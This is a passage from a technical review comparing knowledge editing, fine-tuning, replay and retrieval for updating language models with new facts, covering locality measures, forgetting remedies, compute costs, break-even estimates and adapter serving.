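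With k = 1, the average over all questions is the share of questions where the model's top-ranked token stayed the same. The table includes RLEdit, an editing method that uses reinforcement learning.

| Model | Usual locality score | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 38.6 | 100% |
| WISE | 39.3 | 53.1% |
| MEMIT | 43.3 | 46.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3 | 32.6% |
| RLEdit | 36.7 | 1.7% |

RLEdit changed the model's top answer on more than 98% of unrelated questions but lowered its score on the usual test by less than two points. AlphaEdit scored higher than MEMIT on the usual test but also changed more answers. Several edited models scored higher than the unedited one, possibly because editing had trained them to answer in the dataset's style.

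Liu and colleagues also varied the weight that MEMIT gives to preserving old facts. Lowering it from 1.5 million to 150 reduced the share of unchanged first choices from 82.6% to 29.4%, while the usual score rose from 39.4 to 42.9. The usual test on CounterFact checks whether the old answer remains more likely than the injected one. The same change lowered the score on that test by only 2.6 points, but it reduced the share of unchanged first choices from 95.4% to 74.1%.

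The new measure also has a weakness, because it covers only the first token after the question. If the model's answer changes from "The actor was Hugo Weaving" to "Hugo Weaving", the first token changes even though the fact is the same. The measure therefore detects changes in behaviour reliably but can overstate the loss of knowledge. It would be more informative to save the original model's full answers and use a judge to check whether the edited model's answers mean the same.

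### Replay, separate experts and penalties

Jiang and colleagues tried several remedies on LLaVA-v1.5, including replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones. They added a random sample of the model's original training data equal to 10% of the number of new facts, or about 940 examples. A small sample can be enough because an old example causes almost no change in the weights while the model still answers it well. If the answer gets worse, the loss on that example rises and training pushes the model back towards its earlier answer.

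Mixture-of-experts LoRA (MoELoRA) adds several pairs of small matrices, called experts, instead of one. A router chooses how much each expert contributes, so the layer computes

Wx + Σ gᵢ(x)BᵢAᵢx,

where gᵢ(x) is the weight of expert i for input x. If the router sends new facts and old tasks to different experts, they interfere less.

Regularisation adds a penalty for change to the ordinary loss. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses

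(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the original value of weight i and Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it. Moving a weight with F = 100 by 0.1 costs as much as moving one with F = 1 by 1. Learning without forgetting (LwF) instead penalises changes to the model's output probabilities on the new training examples, which requires no old data.

The table shows some of the 12 ability tests, along with the average loss over all of them.

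| Training | Average loss | MME | OCRBench | MIA-Bench | Conversations over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 1,866 | 30.8 | 66.3 | 26.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 25.9% | 957 | 28.1 | 25.3 | 13.0 |
| LoRA | 25.7% | 1,234 | 25.7 | 29.7 | 13.7 |
| Full fine-tuning with replay | 9.1% | 1,608 | 28.6 | 51.2 | 18.1 |
| LoRA with replay | 6.8% | 1,651 | 28.6 | 62.3 | 19.3 |
| MoELoRA | 8.3% | 1,732 | 20.1 | 65.0 | 18.7 |
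| EWC | 23.0% | 1,360 | 25.7 | 29.8 | 13.4 |
| LwF | 23.2% | 1,424 | 25.6 | 36.2 | 13.7 |

Replay and MoELoRA removed most of the loss, while EWC and LwF helped little. LwF probably helped little because it constrains the model only on pictures paired with requests for a description, which does not directly preserve the tendency to answer "yes" or "no". MoELoRA kept instruction following almost intact but had the lowest OCRBench score of any method in the table, so its separate experts did not protect every ability.

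All the remedies reduced the number of new facts the model learned. Adding replay to full fine-tuning lowered CEM on the injected facts from 18.0% to 11.1%. The model had scored 4.9% before any training. MoELoRA reduced accuracy on the injected facts the most, while EWC and LwF preserved it better. Some of the protection may therefore come from the model learning fewer new facts.

CEM probably overstates this drawback for replay, because long outputs tend to score higher on it. F1 on the same facts rose from 15.2% to 18.0%, which is consistent with the model returning to short answers.

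Replay protects only what the old examples cover. Jiang and colleagues replayed original training data to preserve general abilities, whereas SEEKR in *MedKIT* replays earlier injected facts to preserve those facts. Although SEEKR could store 200 examples, a large share of the 283 updates, it still lost about 21 of its 51 points on earlier facts. When the original training data is unavailable, as it is for many models, a developer can instead use general instruction data or, as in MixSD, answers generated by the model itself.

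## Compute, time and upkeep

Keeping a model current takes compute and time at four stages: preparing the data, injecting the facts, answering each later question, and correcting or removing facts. Retrieval needs very little of either for an update but more for every answer, whereas fine-tuning needs more for the update and less for each answer.

| Method | Preparing data | Injecting facts | Each later answer | Correcting or removing one fact |
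|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, LoRA | Several wordings of each fact, preferably questions with answers | Several passes over all the examples | No extra cost once the changes are part of the weights | Usually a new training run |
| Preference optimisation | The same, plus rejected answers | Two to three times the computation of fine-tuning | As for fine-tuning | As for fine-tuning |
| Retrieval | Documents cut into passages | One pass through a small embedding model | A search and a longer prompt | Replacing a passage |
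| Weight editing | A prompt and answer per fact, plus a sample of facts to preserve | Seconds per fact | No extra cost | Another edit, or a return to saved weights |
| Memory editing | A prompt and answer per fact | Up to 100 seconds or more per fact | Little extra arithmetic, but slow on current software | Easy in GRACE, harder in WISE |

### Preparing the data

Every method needs someone to notice that a fact has changed and check the new version, and estimates of compute leave this work out. For MMKU-Bench, Fu and colleagues had three annotators review the questions and pictures using purpose-built software.

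Training also needs text in a suitable form. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, compared retrieval and fine-tuning on BMW's car manuals and reports of vehicle faults. For fine-tuning, they used GPT-4o to generate 13,936 training questions with answers from 2,168 sections of the manuals. Retrieval needed only the sections themselves, about 232,000 tokens. Indexing them would cost about two cents at the embedding price they give, $0.10 per million tokens.

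More elaborate indexes cost much more. In GraphRAG, a language model first extracts people, places and other entities from the documents and links them in a graph. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) puts the cost of a cheaper version at about $0.41 per megabyte of text, or roughly $428,000 per terabyte.

### Injecting the facts

A model with P parameters needs about 2P operations to process a token, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Passing the derivatives back through the model takes about 4P more, so full fine-tuning takes about 6P operations per token. LoRA takes about 4P in total, because it skips the derivatives for the frozen weights.

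Preference optimisation processes a rejected answer along with each chosen one, which roughly doubles the compute if the two are equally long. DPO's reference model adds about a third more, unless the developer saves and reuses its probabilities. GRPO also has to generate several answers to every question.

In 2024, Ge and colleagues measured the GPU time for injecting their 1,388 facts into LLaMA-7B. The last column shows their totals divided by the number of facts.

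| Method | Total time | Time per fact |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, feed-forward layers only | 1,389 s | 1.0 s |
| LoRA, feed-forward and attention layers | 2,356 s | 1.7 s |
| Full fine-tuning | 5,604 s | 4.0 s |
| ROME | 6,540 s | 4.7 s |
| MEMIT | 8,147 s | 5.9 s |

Weight editing was therefore slower than fine-tuning here. It avoids ordinary training but still has to run gradient descent to find a target value for each fact.

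*MedKIT* found a wider range of times per fact in its weekly batches, from almost zero for adding an entry to a retrieval index to over 100 seconds for WISE. At 100 seconds each, adding the 13,484 updated facts in MMKU-Bench would take one machine more than two weeks.

### Answering questions

*MedKIT* also timed the final models on 50 cases, each containing all the test questions about one fact. Methods that ran on vLLM, a program for serving language models, took about 2 to 10 seconds per case. These included fine-tuning, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, IKE and retrieval, with retrieval near the slow end because of its longer prompts. GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR took about 100 to 500 seconds per case. They change how the model computes its output, which vLLM did not support, so the researchers ran them on the slower HuggingFace library.

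Most of this gap probably comes from the software. The two Gemma models were slow with every method, even those that leave the computation unchanged, because vLLM did not start reliably with them. *MedKIT* also reports that vLLM made open-ended tests 5 to 10 times faster for methods that could use it. WISE adds little arithmetic by comparison, since a second copy of one feed-forward matrix in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 59 million weights, less than 1% of the total.

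The timings combine the delay caused by each memory method with the delay caused by differences in software quality. For now, a developer who chooses one of these methods must either accept slow answers or write the missing software support.

ROME and MEMIT change existing weight matrices. They do not add layers, which is the reason Ge and colleagues give for stating that both methods slow down answering. *MedKIT* served a model edited with MEMIT through vLLM like any other model.

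On the WikiBigEdit benchmark, Thede and colleagues found that retrieval roughly doubled the time for a forward pass, while LoRA added almost nothing. Retrieving 100 entries took three times as long as retrieving one. The doubling is relative to very short prompts. The benchmark's question-answer pairs average about 14 tokens, so two retrieved pairs add only about 27, which would make little difference to a prompt that already contained a long conversation.

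Other retrieval systems use far more text. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) measured 4,900 to 6,500 tokens per question for systems that search once. On the smallest collection, an agent that explored the files itself used 226,000 tokens per question, 39 times as many as BM25, and scored 77.4 against BM25's 74.7. On a collection of 21,614 documents, the agent used 343,000 tokens per question.

### A break-even estimate

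The calculation below is a rough estimate of the number of questions after which fine-tuning and retrieval will have used the same amount of computation.

Let T be the number of training tokens, counting every pass through the data, and c the number of tokens that retrieval adds to each prompt. Full fine-tuning costs about 6PT operations, and the longer prompts cost about 2Pc per question. After n questions the two are equal if

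2Pcn = 6PT, so n = 3T/c.

The number of questions at which retrieval has used as much compute as fine-tuning doesn't depend on model size. Suppose each of MMKU-Bench's 13,484 updated facts takes 50 tokens. Over the six epochs that Fu and colleagues used, the number of training tokens, T, is about 4 million. If retrieval adds 300 tokens to each prompt, it matches the compute of full fine-tuning after about 40,000 questions, or three per fact. LoRA takes 4P operations per training token, so retrieval matches it after about 27,000 questions.

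The result depends heavily on the length of the prompt. The next table keeps the same training run and changes only c.

| Retrieval system | Extra tokens per question | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption above | 300 | 40,000 questions |
| Ten sections of BMW's manuals | 1,100 | 11,000 questions |
| BM25 in *BM25 Wins at Scale* | 5,800 | 2,100 questions |
| File-searching agent in the same study | 226,000 | 54 questions |

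The last two token counts include the instructions and the question, so the true break-even points are somewhat higher. Short records also raise the break-even point. Ten epochs of training on all 6.9 million tokens of WikiBigEdit would break even with 27-token prompts only after about 7.6 million questions.

The estimate also leaves out the pictures in MMKU-Bench's training examples, which a vision-language model converts to tokens too. If each picture took 1,000 tokens, the break-even point would rise from 40,000 to about 850,000 questions, assuming that retrieval added only text. The estimate doesn't count the work of writing the training examples or trying out different settings either. *MedKIT* used about 1,000 GPU-hours to tune its methods, on top of 7,200 for the main experiments. For retrieval, the estimate ignores the search itself, which Sturm and colleagues treat as negligible,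 and any savings from prompt caching.

More importantly, the two methods differ in accuracy. On MMKU-Bench's updated facts, giving the model the correct ("gold") context scored nearly twice as high as full fine-tuning. Real retrieval would score lower, but a developer should still compare accuracy before choosing the cheaper method.

For synthetic document fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, or about 20 million tokens for one pass. With LoRA, that training would break even with a 300-token prompt only after about 130,000 questions about that fact. They also mixed in ordinary web pages, which would roughly double the figure if the pages were as long as the documents. A language model must also write and revise all the documents. The method may be worthwhile for a few facts that the model must apply widely, but hardly for thousands of routine updates.

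### Hosting fees and wrong answers

Commercial prices do not follow the operation counts closely. Sturm and colleagues used Microsoft's prices from June 2025, when training GPT-4o cost $27.50 per million tokens, ten times the price of input tokens. Their manual questions and answers contain about 474,000 tokens, so one epoch of training would cost about $13. Hosting the fine-tuned model cost $1.70 an hour, or $286 a week, whether or not anyone used it.

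By their figures, a retrieval answer cost about 0.46 cents, compared with 0.12 cents for a fine-tuned one, excluding training and hosting. Fine-tuned GPT-4o also wrote shorter answers, averaging 26 tokens compared with 55 with retrieval. With weekly retraining, fine-tuning becomes cheaper above about 88,000 questions a week. The hosting fee accounts for nearly all of that threshold.

Sturm and colleagues then added the cost of checking and replacing wrong answers. Their formula for the expected cost of a correct answer is

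[G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)] / [1 − R(1 − S)],

where G is the cost of generating an answer, V the cost of checking it, and H the cost of having a person answer instead. S is the probability that the model is right, and R the probability that the user tries again after a wrong answer. They set V at $0.10 and H at $1.

If the user never retries, the formula reduces to G + V + H(1 − S). Each percentage point of accuracy then saves one cent, which is more than it costs to generate an answer with retrieval. This is why retrieval had the lowest total cost in their tests even though they rated it the most expensive to run. On the fault reports, an unadapted model cost $1.43 per correct answer, more than having a person do the work.

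Their test probably understates what fine-tuning can do. They trained the GPT models for only one epoch, which did not significantly change GPT-4o's accuracy on the manuals. Other studies needed many more passes to teach new facts.

### Prompt caching and shared adapters

Before a model writes an answer, it computes vectors called keys and values for each token in the prompt. (These keys are unrelated to the ones in knowledge editing.) Prompt caching saves these vectors so that a later request beginning with the same text can reuse them. It works well for fixed instructions or a short list of facts that every prompt includes.

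Retrieval benefits less from caching, because each question brings different passages. A token's vectors also depend on the text before it, so the system cannot simply reuse a passage's stored vectors when different text precedes it. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), an overview of serving systems, describes Cache-Craft, which manages stored vectors for individual passages, and warns that sharing caches between customers creates privacy and security risks. If caching cut the cost of the extra tokens to a tenth (an invented figure), the break-even point in the first example would rise from 40,000 to 400,000 questions.

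LoRA matrices from fine-tuning can be merged into the model's weights without adding computation to each answer, but every merged version needs its own full copy of the weights. A company with hundreds of customers or subjects therefore usually keeps one base model and adds the right LoRA matrices, called an adapter, for each request.

*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examines this arrangement at an unnamed company with over 1,000 adapters. For one of the company's models, the five most popular adapters received more than 70% of the requests. An adapter is typically about 1% of the size of its model, so 500 adapters for a 200-gigabyte model would take up about a terabyte.

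Larger adapters also slow answers. With a 2,000-token prompt on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a rank-128 adapter took 2.7 times as long as a rank-8 adapter to produce the first token. Serving the two together increased the longest waiting times for the rank-8 adapter by 84%, because the software processes the whole group at the larger rank. Jaiswal and colleagues' system, which places adapters according to their rank and demand, needed up to 50% fewer GPUs to meet the same response-time targets.

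Smaller kinds of adapter reduce the problem further. *Scute* (2026) tested two that store only a few vectors per customer and take up a few megabytes, compared with 0.34 gigabytes for a rank-64 LoRA adapter. One RTX A6000 GPU served 1,024 of them at 1.5 times the request rate it could sustain with equivalent LoRA adapters. These speed tests did not measure whether such small adapters can hold thousands of new facts.

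### Correcting and removing facts

Correcting a passage in a document store takes almost no computation. Embedding a corrected section of BMW's manuals would cost about a thousandth of a cent. Finding other copies of the old fact will usually cost far more.

With fine-tuning, retraining from the original weights without one of the 13,484 facts takes almost as much compute as injecting all of them. Training only on a correction takes less compute but can damage the model's knowledge of other facts.

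Each retraining also restarts the break-even calculation. A developer who retrains every week on the full set in the first example needs 40,000 questions a week to break even, or about four a minute, day and night. Retrieval therefore tends to be the better choice for facts that change often, even when the model is in fairly heavy use.

If a developer splits the facts evenly among 100 adapters, updating one fact requires retraining only the adapter that contains it, which takes about 1% of the compute needed to retrain all of them. But the system must choose the right adapter for each question, and a question that combines facts from two adapters may need both.

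A developer who saved the weight change from a batch of MEMIT edits could subtract it later. This would not exactly undo the batch's effects, because MEMIT would have calculated any later changes with that batch in place. A developer can also overwrite a single fact with another edit, which takes a few seconds and carries some risk of altering neighbouring facts.

Removing the whole memory after memory editing restores the original model, which is why Thede and colleagues describe WISE's edits as reversible. Removing a single fact from WISE is harder, because facts can share weights in the merged side memory. GRACE lets users delete single entries, but a fact stored in several wordings may have several entries.
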